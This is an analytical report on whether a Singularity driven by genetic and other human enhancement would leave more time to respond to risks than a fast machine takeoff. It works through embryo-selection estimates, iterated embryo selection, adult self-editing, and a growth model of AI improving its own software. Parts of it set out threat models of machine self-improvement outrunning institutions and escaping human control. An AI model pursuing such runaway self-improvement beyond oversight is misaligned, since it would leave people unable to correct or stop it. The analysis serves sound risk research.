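# Would a Singularity led by enhanced humans leave time to respond to its risks? A comparison with fast machine takeoff

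## The two scenarios and the argument that compares them

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical transition that would follow the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and after which earlier models of progress would stop working. Engineers might build machines that think better than people do, or people might raise their own intelligence by changing their genes and brain tissue or by linking themselves closely to computers. Some writers find human enhancement much less alarming than machine intelligence. They think it would move slowly and stay understandable, so society could notice and correct its mistakes along the way, whereas a machine able to improve itself might be far ahead before any government had reacted. Many people have disputed that a Singularity is plausible, including the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

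### The intelligence explosion and the Singularity

Both scenarios rest on an argument that the statistician I. J. Good (1965) made about machines in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind, and he concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". His abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so he did not mean this as a warning.

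This loop does not require a machine. If some group of people became intelligent enough to find better ways of making people intelligent, their successors could find better ways still. The loop, in which a more capable mind designs a still more capable one, is called recursive self-improvement. The cycle time is how long one round takes, from the design of one mind to the point where that mind can design the next. The logic is the same whether a round takes an hour or a generation, but a generation gives everyone outside the loop far more time to respond.

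The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of accelerating technology as approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), also known as *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge reserved the term for an event whose essence is superhuman intellect, without which he thought the world would merely get a glut of technical riches. He presented the essay at a NASA-sponsored symposium that March, and wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

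Vinge's argument for expecting a break with the past starts from natural selection. Animals adapt, but often no faster than selection can work, because every trial has to happen in the real world. Humans can run trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that minds running such simulations at much higher speeds would open a gap like the one between humans and other animals, and would produce still more intelligent minds on a still shorter time scale. He also quoted Good's passage, including the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, and complained that Good had not followed up the disturbing part. He wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

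Superintelligence, the usual word for the end point of the process, means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a qualitatively different mind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a thousand years of life as a sped-up dog would produce one human insight.

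### Artificial minds and amplified ones

Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users;
- interfaces between people and computers so intimate that the users themselves count as superhuman;
- biological science that improves natural human intellect.

The first three routes, as he pointed out, depend on better computer hardware. The claim of a slow and manageable Singularity fits most naturally with the fourth, which doesn't depend on it.

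Vinge contrasted artificial intelligence, the building of separate artificial minds, with what he called intelligence amplification. In 1993 he used the second term for networks and interfaces, and applied it loosely enough to include a person with a doctorate and a good workstation, who he thought could already get the top mark on any written intelligence test in existence. In a later conference talk, Vinge (2005) divided amplification into two branches, the radical endpoint of research on human–computer interfaces and an outcome of bioscience. Here the term covers both branches and means raising human intelligence, by biology or by close coupling to computers. Biological enhancement is the part that works through genes, drugs or brain tissue.

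Human-computer coupling and biological enhancement differ in what has to improve. In a coupled system, much of the thinking happens in hardware. Vinge later paraphrased the writer David Brin's description of such a system, in which the computer acts as an extra layer of cortex with scalable processing power while the organic part still supplies desires and goals. The computer part could be upgraded about as fast as any other computer. Biological enhancement has no computer part, so every gain requires changes to living tissue.

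The two branches can overlap in practice. Vinge's 1993 essay discusses direct links into the brain, and he judged that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims. A connection into the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but it would need a huge number of very precisely placed electrodes. He suggested avoiding this difficulty by having the electrodes present while the brain was forming, and proposed experiments on animal embryos. An animal raised this way would be a product of both branches.

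### How fast a transition could go

Takeoff is the period between roughly human-level intelligence and superintelligence. The standard treatment for machines is the fourth chapter of *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014). His takeoff begins when a machine matches a representative adult in a developed country, with the information sources and technical aids such a person has. The second milestone is when the machine equals the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. Takeoff ends at "strong superintelligence", which is vastly beyond that combined capability and is a stricter standard than the ordinary definition of superintelligence. Before then, the system may reach what Bostrom calls the crossover, after which recursive self-improvement takes over and the system's own work contributes more to its further improvement than anyone else's.

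The scheme needs a small adjustment for people, who start at the human level by definition. Bostrom fixes his baseline at the abilities of 2014, even if individual humans improve afterwards, so we can date the start of a human-led takeoff to when enhancement first raises people clearly above that baseline.

He then sorts takeoffs by their length, and for each class describes what people could still do.

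A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, so political processes have time to adapt. People can try one approach, watch it fail and try another. Universities can train new experts, and groups who are losing out can organise. Nations that fear an arms race can negotiate treaties and work out how to enforce them. Bostrom expects most earlier preparations to become obsolete, because people would find better solutions during the transition.

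A moderate takeoff lasts months or years, which leaves some chance to respond but little time to analyse the situation, test alternatives or solve hard coordination problems. People could use existing political systems and security arrangements but could not build new ones. A small group of insiders might keep a project secret throughout, although a state that was watching for such projects could nationalise one or shut it down. Bostrom expects turbulence. He imagines mass protests by laid-off workers as digital minds flood the labour market, and small groups with an unusual chance to gain disproportionate influence.

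A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days. The outcome could be settled before anyone notices anything, so humanity's fate depends essentially on preparations already in place. At the slow end of this range, people might still manage something as simple as opening the briefcase that holds a president's nuclear codes, but only if they had planned it in advance.

Other authors divide the scale differently. In his 2005 talk, Vinge distinguished only between a hard takeoff, which takes perhaps less than 100 hours and has no obvious precursors, and a soft one, which takes years and which he much preferred. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, call a transition fast if it takes months, weeks or days and slow if it takes years or decades. They also allow a different endpoint, a world in which artificial intelligences do almost all economically productive work.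 A three-year transition would be moderate for Bostrom, soft for Vinge and slow for Cotton-Barratt and Ord. Here, "fast" and "slow" have Bostrom's meaning except in descriptions of another author's view.

Bostrom concedes that nothing as quick as a fast or moderate takeoff has a precedent outside myth and religion. The Agricultural Revolution took centuries to millennia and the Industrial Revolution decades to centuries. He nevertheless thinks a slow takeoff improbable for machines, and he analyses the question with a simple ratio:

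$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. Bostrom says the expression is only qualitative, because nobody has specified how to measure any of its terms. It still separates two reasons why an enhanced-human path might be slow. Few capable people may be working on it, or brains may be hard to improve however many people do.

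### The human-pace argument

In *The Technological Singularity*, his notes for a talk at a conference on applications of artificial intelligence, Vinge (2010) wrote that many of the Singularity's enthusiasts see amplification as "a safe and comforting path". They reason that people whose own intelligence keeps rising might be able to follow the change and find their way through it, much as earlier generations did with the technological upheavals of their day. Vinge accepted that amplification could proceed gradually, but thought an abrupt and extreme version would not be especially safe, given what human beings are like.

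The reason he reports is about understanding and doesn't directly concern speed. The same is true of his 2005 argument that amplification might let researchers keep up as events neared the edge of a runaway. He added that this might not slow the transition, but it could allow some thoughtful consideration and control. The claim that a human-led Singularity would also be slow needs separate support, which comes from biology. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, says in its entry on genetic enhancement that maturation takes time, which limits the overall rate of growth.

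Put the two strands together, add what is needed to get from them to a conclusion about safety, and the result is the human-pace argument. It has four premises:

1. Biology sets a long cycle time. A round of enhancement ends only when the enhanced people can design the next one.
2. People would understand the change, since those who direct it and those who undergo it are human.
3. Institutions can act within that time. They can recognise a danger and bring it under an enforced rule before further rounds have put it out of reach.
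4. Time to act lowers the risk.

The conclusion is that a Singularity led by enhanced humans would be less dangerous than a fast machine takeoff because it would be slow and intelligible enough for humanity to respond to its risks.

Premise 3 is a comparison between two lengths of time. One is the institutional response time, which runs from the first credible warning of a danger to a rule or practice that is enforced. Call it *R*. The other is the time left after the warning, which is the cycle time *T* multiplied by the number of rounds *n* that remain before the danger becomes irreversible. Institutions act in time if

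$$n \times T > R.$$

Invented numbers can illustrate how much *T* matters. Suppose that institutions need fifteen years to respond. If a round of enhancement takes twenty-five years, a warning one round ahead is enough. If a round takes one month, the warning has to come more than 180 rounds ahead, when the eventual danger may still look minor. Premise 2 affects *n*, because people who understand a development can foresee trouble earlier. Premises 1 and 2 can therefore compensate for each other to some extent, since institutions can manage with less foresight if the cycle is very long, and with a shorter cycle if their foresight is good.

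Premise 4 concerns how useful the time is once people have it, which depends on the type of risk. State risks accumulate for as long as a situation lasts, so a longer transition means more exposure to them. A step risk comes from the transition itself, however long it takes, so extra years of preparation might help without adding exposure.

### The contrast with machines

People who worry about machine intelligence in effect deny premises 1 to 3. They expect a short cycle time because a machine has no childhood. Bostrom notes that one can quickly make as many exact copies of a piece of software as the available hardware allows, while biological brains reproduce slowly and each new one starts out helpless, with no memory of what its parents learned.

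They also doubted that people would understand what was happening. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Vinge thought the event that set off the runaway might surprise even the researchers responsible, who would believe they were just adjusting some parameters.

If the cycle is short and the warning comes late, institutions cannot act in time. This is clearest in Bostrom's fast case, but a takeoff longer than hours or days raises the same worry. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a recent paper from the research group Forethought, discusses AI that can meaningfully substitute for human research labour. Such AI would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months, and laws and agencies that were adequate at the slower pace could easily fail.

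The human-pace argument fails for machines if even one of the three premises is false of them. A machine takeoff could be slow without anyone understanding it, or it could be understandable and finish in a week. Premise 4 is common ground, because anyone who fears machine intelligence for leaving no time to react assumes that such time would help.

The claim that the world would be safer on the human path follows from this contrast only with two further assumptions. The first is that the human path stays slow. It could speed up even if its cycle time is long at the start, since enhanced people would presumably use their abilities however they liked, which could include building machines. Bostrom argues that superintelligence in any form could in time develop the technology for every other form, and could do so faster than present-day humans could create the first. Vinge likewise described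 the different paths as concurrent and interacting, with advances in artificial intelligence often finding uses in amplification and vice versa.

The second assumption is that the human path arrives first. In 1993 Vinge thought amplification was very likely a much easier road to superhumanity than pure artificial intelligence, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. But he was referring to networks and interfaces, and their arriving early would not mean that biological enhancement does too. If machines reach superintelligence while the first enhanced children are still at school, all four premises could be true of the human path without protecting anyone.

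## How fast biological enhancement could proceed

Premise 1 of the human-pace argument is that biology sets a long cycle time. How long depends mostly on whether a method works on embryos or on adults. A person enhanced as an embryo needs a couple of decades to grow up before they can design anything, and a method that works on adults could skip those decades. The size of each gain also matters, because ten small steps, a generation apart, give everyone else more chances to notice and react than one large step does.

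### Choosing among embryos

The simplest method, embryo screening, changes no genes. In in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body and transfer an embryo to the womb. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, a review of embryo testing, explains that clinics test the embryos before transfer by removing a few cells from each one five to seven days after fertilisation and analysing the DNA. Clinics already do this to avoid serious single-gene diseases and abnormal numbers of chromosomes.

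Intelligence has no single gene behind it. Researchers compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their test results, estimate a tiny effect for each of a great many genetic variants, and add the effects up into one number, called a polygenic score. Parents who wanted a more intelligent child could then pick the embryo with the highest score. The quality of the score is *r*², the share of the variance in IQ that it predicts. For *n* embryos,

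$$\text{expected gain} = E_n \times 15 \times \sqrt{\frac{r^2}{2}}$$

where *Eₙ* is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. The 2 appears because the embryos are siblings. If couples pair up at random, half of the variance in scores lies between families and half within them, and a couple can choose only within its own family.

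Take ten embryos and a score with *r*² = 0.10. *Eₙ* is then 1.54. The predicted IQs of the embryos have a standard deviation of 15 × √0.05, or 3.35 points. Multiplying the two gives an expected gain of about 5 points over the couple's average embryo. The same calculation for other cases gives these gains, in IQ points:

| Embryos to choose from | *r*² = 0.05 | *r*² = 0.10 | *r*² = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
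| 5 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 10.9 | 24.3 |

Better scores increase the gain only in proportion to the square root of *r*². Adding embryos helps even less, since choosing from a thousand yields only about twice the gain of choosing from ten.

The formula assumes that the effects of variants simply add up and that partners are not genetically similar in the trait. The more similar they are, the less their embryos vary and the more the formula overstates the gain. It also assumes that the score separates siblings as well as it separates strangers, and that whichever embryo the parents choose will survive to birth. These last two assumptions are optimistic.

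Published estimates differ a good deal. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) estimated what selection could achieve once good scores existed. In their simulation of ten million couples, described in the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), the best of ten embryos averaged 11.5 IQ points above a random one. The simulation assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points among one couple's embryos, which corresponds to an *r*² of 0.50 in the formula.

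*Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) used an existing genetic score to estimate how much embryo selection could raise IQ. The score predicted 4.3% of the variance in cognitive ability among 919 young Greek men, all air force recruits, whose genomes and test results were available. The study paired the men at random into 500 imaginary couples and simulated the shuffling of chromosomes to give each couple ten offspring. Choosing the highest-scoring of the ten gave an average gain of about 3 IQ points. A typical IVF cycle yields only five usable embryos, and with five the gain fell to about 2.5 points.

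Most of the gap between the two papers' estimates, 3 and 11.5 points, exists because one uses the genetic score available in 2019 and the other assumes a better one that geneticists might have some day. If the score explains 4.3% of the variance, the formula gives a gain of 3.4 points for the best of ten embryos, close to what Karavani and colleagues found.

Polygenic scores have since improved somewhat. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a blog post that repeats the exercise with 100,000 simulated families, finds a gain of 6 points from selecting the best of ten embryos, which corresponds to an *r*² of about 0.14. The post compares this gain with the average change of 8 points when a person retakes the test a month later. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, puts the most that common genetic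 variants could contribute at 9 points for the best of ten, based on an estimate that they explain about a third of the variance in current test scores.

All these figures assume that the best embryo becomes a child, but often it doesn't. Some eggs are abnormal, some embryos don't survive freezing, and others fail to implant or end in miscarriage. When Gwern modelled these losses using data from two groups of IVF patients and the best score available in 2016, the expected gain fell to 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other.

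A score can also predict well in the general population but poorly among siblings, because part of what it predicts may come from ancestry or family circumstances that siblings share. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* reports a recent test of breast-cancer scores in families and in embryos being tested for serious inherited conditions. Such scores work less well among family members than among strangers, and the differences between embryos were usually modest. Choosing by score instead of by the usual grading of embryo quality typically moved the chosen embryo by only 10 to 12 points in the score ranking. Breast cancer is a different trait from intelligence, so this result is only a warning about intelligence scores. But if *r*² among siblings were half of the 0.10 in the worked example, the gain would drop from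 5.2 points to 3.6.

Even with embryo selection, an individual child's IQ could vary widely. Karavani and colleagues tested selection for height, which genetic scores predict much better than IQ, using data from 28 real families with an average of nearly ten grown children each. The sibling with the highest score was the tallest in only 7 families, and was shorter than the siblings' average in 5. Even if a much improved score predicted 30% of the variance in IQ, a child chosen from ten embryos would have a 95% range of 84 to 134, compared with 70 to 130 without selection. Selecting for higher IQ can also raise the risk of autism and anorexia, which are genetically correlated with it.

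Parents can already buy polygenic embryo screening, and the first baby chosen with polygenic scores was born in mid-2020. But *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, still describes the practice as experimental and notes that most of the data come from models. Fertility clinics do not offer it as standard care, and professional societies have warned that it is not ready, according to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*.

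Embryo selection would raise average IQ scores more slowly than they rose for much of the twentieth century. *SRG 4*, another instalment of the reading group on Bostrom's book, summarises this earlier rise, called the Flynn effect. It was about 3 points per decade, or 7 to 8 points over a 25-year generation. If every couple in a country chose the best of ten embryos using a genetic score with *r*² = 0.10, the country's average would rise by about 5 points in a generation. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* predicts significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years.

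### Editing embryos

In gene editing, a laboratory injects an embryo with molecular tools such as CRISPR, which cut DNA at a chosen place so that one sequence can replace another. This could introduce variants that neither parent carries, so the gains do not depend on what a couple's embryos happen to contain, and in principle they have no obvious limit.

Editing embryos to raise IQ requires knowing which variants cause the difference, whereas a polygenic score can use markers that merely sit near those variants. Each edit also adds very little. The largest known effects of single common variants are around half an IQ point, and most are far smaller, so a gain of twenty points would take at least forty successful edits. Every edit carries some risk of damaging DNA elsewhere in the genome. Gwern judged that editing could not yet scale beyond a few changes per embryo.

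Embryo editing has already produced children. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to try to make them resistant to HIV, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. Someone could go further and build whole chromosomes from scratch, with the best-scoring version of every variant. Gwern estimated that a complete synthetic genome would cost around a billion dollars and thought the technique was probably decades away.

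Better editing would raise the gain per child. It would do nothing about how long the child takes to grow up.

### The wait after birth

If an enhanced person starts doing original research at 25, and laboratory work and pregnancy take another year, each cycle lasts 26 years. Four cycles take more than a century.

The figure of 25 years per round is debatable, because the person who finds the next improvement need not be a parent of the next generation. The relevant period runs from birth until someone can outthink the previous designers. Twelve years seems about the minimum, since children of that age approach adult reasoning, though they know far less. Enhanced children might finish their education faster, but large changes to the brain might require a longer childhood. Even if a twelve-year-old could design the next improvement, a round would take about thirteen years, and a takeoff of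 several rounds would be slow in Bostrom's sense.

The time enhanced children take to mature is the strongest support for premise 1, because it applies whichever embryo technology is used. But this delay slows only the recursive loop, in which enhanced people improve the technology further. Meanwhile, ordinary scientists can collect more data, improve polygenic scores and make editing safer, and parents can use each improvement as it arrives. Babies born in 2050 might therefore be considerably more enhanced than those born in 2040, even if no enhanced person has contributed to the progress.

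Safety testing could lengthen the cycle further. The philosopher David Pearce points out in *The Biointelligence Explosion* (Pearce, 2012) that randomised trials of radical genetic enhancement would take decades because humans live so long. Trials for intelligence would be slow because the outcome of interest is an adult mind. If a regulator required one trial group to grow up before allowing general use, and the beneficiaries then needed another 25 years to mature, a round would take about half a century. Parents and clinics might not wait for such trials, since they did not wait for them before using polygenic screening.

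People also have to want the procedure. IVF is invasive, uncomfortable and expensive, and for that reason Gwern doubted that uptake of embryo selection could ever exceed about 10% of the US population. Low uptake would slow any effect on society at large, but it matters less for the feedback loop, which needs only enough enhanced researchers to produce the next design.

### Many generations in one laboratory step

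The maturation argument assumes that each round of genetic selection has to pass through a living person. One proposed technique would remove that assumption. According to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, an encyclopedia-style entry, Carl Shulman first described it in its present form in 2009. He and Bostrom later set out the procedure:

1. Test a number of embryos and select those with the highest scores.
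2. Take stem cells from the selected embryos and turn them into sperm and eggs, which mature within six months or less.
3. Cross these to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until large genetic changes have accumulated.

Iterated embryo selection is faster than cattle breeding because each generation takes only a few months in a dish, whereas a calf has to grow up before it can have calves of its own. No one is born until the last round of selection is finished.

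With the modest score in the worked example, each round gains 5 IQ points, so ten rounds would gain 50 points in five years. Ten rounds of ordinary selection, at one round per human generation, would take about 250 years. A 50-point gain would put the average child of the programme at a level that about one person in 2,300 reaches today. With the better score that Shulman and Bostrom assumed, ten rounds would gain 115 points on paper, though it isn't clear what that would mean, since IQ tests rank people against one another and nobody is near that level. Both totals are too high as forecasts, because each round uses up some of the genetic variation, and a score derived from ordinary people becomes less reliable as the embryos differ more from them.

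So repeated selection would make the change abrupt, although it would hardly alter the cycle time as defined here, because a newborn would still need 25 years to become a designer. Changes that might have been spread over ten generations, with a chance to see how each one turned out before the next, would instead appear in a single group of children.

In the inequality *n* × *T* > *R*, *n*, the number of rounds before a possible danger, falls from ten to one. With a cycle of about 30 years, including five in the laboratory, and the hypothetical 15-year response time used earlier, institutions could act in time if the warning came when the laboratory work began or when the babies were born, but not if it came only when the children were about to start their careers. Teachers would presumably notice a class of such children long before then.

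The obstacle is step 2. Scientists have made working sperm and eggs from mouse stem cells and used them to produce healthy offspring, but this is harder with human cells. *Assisted Reproductive Technology*, a review of fertility treatments, reports that a group at Kyoto University produced precursors of human sex cells in 2024. According to *Female Reproductive System Assembloids in Health and Disease*, human precursors surrounded by suitable supporting cells have since entered the early phase of meiosis, the division that halves the number of chromosomes, and some experimental systems have produced cells that resemble eggs. Researchers have not yet made functional human sex cells. In February 2026, Chang, Trimp and colleagues were still studying which surrounding cells the human precursors need to develop further (*Reconstitution of the cellular niche requirements for primordial germ cell-like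 cell progression*).

A laboratory-made sperm or egg would need correct imprints as well as the ability to take part in fertilisation. Imprints are chemical marks on some genes that determine whether the mother's or the father's copy is active. *Genetic and Epigenetic Risks of Male Infertility in ART* reports that laboratory-made sex cells show abnormal imprints in preclinical work. Repeated selection would put the same genetic line through this process many times, so errors might build up with no children born along the way to reveal them. *Methods for strong human germline engineering*, a survey of routes that its author finds plausibly feasible within two decades, treats getting the imprints right as a separate task from getting the desired genes.

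Demand for such embryos is also uncertain. Shulman and Bostrom note that, to avoid harm from inbreeding, a programme would need many donors or would have to use some of its selection to remove harmful recessive genes. The children would be less closely related to the people who raised them, which could put parents off. Gwern guessed that the first embryos would cost $1 million to $100 million, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that a programme could spread that cost over many children.

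Gwern called repeated selection one of the scariest possibilities on his list and the hardest to evaluate. Using mostly 2016 and 2017 figures, he estimated that it was more than ten years away, perhaps decades. The state of the science in 2026 is consistent with that estimate. He also noted that everyone had expected human cloning long ago, yet as far as anyone knows it has never happened. Even if a method works in the laboratory, there is no guarantee that anyone will pay to turn it into a medical procedure.

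### Enhancing adults

Drugs would be the quickest way to enhance an adult. A laboratory can change a dose overnight and see the effect on attention or memory within hours. But a self-improvement loop needs gains that build on one another, and Pearce, who is not sceptical about enhancement, grants that the effects of such drugs are brief and that their benefits, if any, do not accumulate. There is also little evidence that the effects are large. *SRG 4* mentions that Gwern would not be surprised if creatine, a common food supplement, gave normal people 3 extra IQ points. If it did, people would gain the 3 points once, and taking more creatine would presumably add nothing.

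Premise 1 is weakest for brain–computer interfaces, because their computer part can improve without waiting for anyone to grow up. For now, they are limited by their connection to the brain. Researchers test current implants mainly in people with paralysis, to restore movement or speech, and each device requires surgery. Bostrom doubted that implants would do much for healthy people. A fast chip with a slow link to the brain would offer little beyond what a fast external computer offers without surgery.

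The remaining possibility is to edit the genes of a living adult. In gene therapy, doctors deliver new or corrected genetic material to some of a patient's cells, and the patient's children do not inherit the change. In December 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration approved its first treatment based on CRISPR, in which specialists remove blood stem cells from a patient with sickle-cell disease, edit them, and return them to the body. Doctors cannot do this with the brain, so an enhancement would have to reach enormous numbers of neurons where they are. It would also have to work on a brain that has finished growing, although many of the variants in a polygenic score may have their effect while the brain is forming.

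### Pearce's explosion and Nourbakhsh's reply

Pearce nevertheless thought that adults were where the explosion would come from. He had no quarrel with the slow view of embryos. In his account parents will select and then design their children, and each generation will raise the next one's intelligence, but the gains will play out over "hundreds and perhaps thousands of years". He did not think that such a process deserved the name of a Biosingularity. (His estimate supposes one step per human generation, which is exactly what repeated selection in the laboratory would avoid.)

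Pearce imagined that enhancement could accelerate through "biohackers" who edit their own genes, become more intelligent, and use the extra intelligence to find the next edit. They would begin with single genes, move on to clusters and eventually change hundreds at a time. They would also grow new neurons from stem cells and might reshape the skull to make room for a bigger brain. Narrow AI would help throughout by simulating proposed changes before anyone tried them. He wrote that this kind of growth is almost unnoticeable at first, "and then explodes". He expected it to reach its developed form later this century. In a later web version, he called CRISPR a game-changer but kept the same timescales.

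He also explained why trals, ethics review and regulation might not slow enhancement. Since everyone except identical twins is genetically unique, well-controlled trials of such edits would be hard or impossible to run, and most proposals would not pass an ethics committee. Biohackers would therefore bypass ethics review, much as users of unlicensed drugs do now. He expected governments to try to regulate personal editing but was unsure whether they would succeed. He forecast that kits for editing one's own genes would cost almost nothing by about 2030.

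Pearce doesn't say how long one round of self-editing would take, and the time left to respond to risks depends on it. If a round took a year, institutions with a fifteen-year response time would need a warning more than fifteen rounds ahead. His own example suggests that the rounds would not go smoothly. The neuroscientist Joe Tsien and his colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene for a receptor involved in learning. The mice learned better, but they also seem to have become more sensitive to pain. Pearce suggests that a person with the same edit could add a second one, to a gene that regulates pain. He admits that the factors to consider would soon multiply, but trusts powerful software to deal with them.

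The roboticist Illah Nourbakhsh, whose reply follows Pearce's chapter in the same book, did not share that trust. As a system grows more complex, testers can check less of what it might do. He cites the Toyota Prius's brake failures, which got past engineers whose job was to prevent them because the fault appeared only when several components interacted in a rare way. A human body is vastly more complicated than a Prius. People who edited themselves would need tools like those of a software company, including a way to return to their last working version and a debugger that could isolate part of the brain without causing a loss of consciousness.

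His other example comes from robotics in the 1980s, when researchers hoped to build a robot in layers. They would get a simple behaviour working, lock it in, and add a more advanced one on top. The second layer caused errors in the first, which took unexpected effort to repair. By the fourth layer the side effects had overwhelmed the original project, and the money ran out. Nourbakhsh expected self-editing to go the same way. After some number of major revisions, people would spend all their time undoing unintended consequences instead of making improvements.

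If he is right, what Bostrom calls recalcitrance rises with every round, and the loop slows down just where Pearce expects it to take off. This argument includes no biological data, though, and its analogies fit some kinds of enhancement better than others. Replacing common genetic variants with others that millions of healthy people already carry is fairly safe, at least when only a few are replaced. Enlarging an adult's cortex is much more like adding a fourth layer to the robot. Pearce needs changes of the second kind, because rearranging existing variants cannot produce the unexplored forms of mind he wants to reach.

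Both men think self-editors would first need computer models good enough to show what a change would do to a whole person, so that they could try out thousands of changes without living through the results. Nourbakhsh called such a model the "Everything Engine" and wrote that it did not exist and that steady growth in computing speed would not produce it. Without it, people have to test each edit in a real brain and wait, possibly for years, to see what happens. A working model could make the cycle time for adults very short, but the pace of human enhancement would then depend on progress in computing.

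## How fast machine intelligence could improve itself

Software doesn't have to grow up, as enhanced children do, and a company can copy a finished AI system at once. Faster chips make the same program run faster. Engineers can change one part of the program, run thousands of tests on the new version overnight and go back to the old one if the results are worse. Nourbakhsh's self-editing humans would have needed tools to test and undo changes in the same way.

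Each round of improvement to present AI systems still takes time. These systems are neural networks, which acquire their abilities in a long training run that adjusts billions of numbers, and a large improvement often requires a new run. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, note that training a system from scratch takes months. If a full round takes six months, 52 rounds fit into one 26-year round of embryo enhancement. Developers can make some improvements in days or weeks by giving a finished system extra training or better tools.

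AI can also serve as the researchers. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a Hyperdimensional newsletter essay on automating AI research, predicts that within a year or two the effective workforce of each leading laboratory will grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands, then hundreds of thousands. It expects almost all of these workers to be AI agents, which do not sleep or eat.

In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops: AI writes better AI software, AI designs better chips, and AI helps to manufacture more chips. The two hardware loops have to wait for factories. The software loop could in principle run on chips that already exist, so the fear of a very fast takeoff rests mostly on it.

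### A model of the software loop

Economists have a standard model of how research effort turns into technical progress, and several authors have applied it to AI. Let *A* be the capability of the software, measured by its efficiency: if *A* doubles, developers need half as much computing power to train a system of a given ability. Let *L* be the amount of research labour. Then

$$\text{growth rate of } A = k \cdot L^{\lambda} \cdot A^{-\beta}$$

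where *k* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra labour helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers get in each other's way and duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly improvements become harder to find as the software gets better. With a fixed number of human researchers and a positive *β*, growth slows down.

Now suppose that AI does the research. If software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research, *L* is proportional to *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A* raised to the power *λ − β*. Each doubling of *A* then takes

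$$2^{\beta - \lambda}$$

times as long as the one before. If *λ* is larger than *β*, the extra labour more than makes up for the extra difficulty, and the doublings get shorter. If *β* is larger, they get longer. With a first doubling of six months, the arithmetic runs as follows:

| *λ − β* | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Ten doublings in total | Twenty doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
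| 0.2 | 5.2 months | 1.7 months | 35 months | 43 months |
| 0 | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months | 120 months |
| −0.2 | 6.9 months | 21 months | 121 months | 605 months |

In the top row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 46 months. No real system can do that, because something the model leaves out, such as the length of a training run, would limit the pace first. If no doubling could take less than a month, for example, the top row would hold for thirteen doublings, a little over three years, and *A* would then double once a month.

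A small change in the exponents can determine whether the loop runs away or fades, so much of the dispute about takeoff is about the sign of *λ − β*. But even a fading loop can be fast compared with institutions. In the bottom row, the software becomes about a thousand times more efficient in ten years, while the institutions in the earlier example needed fifteen years.

The starting figure of six months is plausible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of recent progress in AI software that range from about threefold to tenfold a year. Those rates correspond to doubling times of roughly seven and a half months and three and a half months.

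### Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posed the problem in similar terms in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). For him, the key issue is the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further a mind improves by spending its gains on improving itself. He introduced the idea with the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A reactor's multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

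Fermi's pile ran at *k* = 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly only because it needed the 0.6% of neutrons that appeared after a delay, when short-lived fission products decayed. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. When a process has a return just above 1, the delay therefore determines whether people can shut it down in time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI research with separate terms for how much a better AI speeds up later research, how much harder further progress becomes, and the delay before an improvement increases research ability. This delay is close to what this report calls cycle time.

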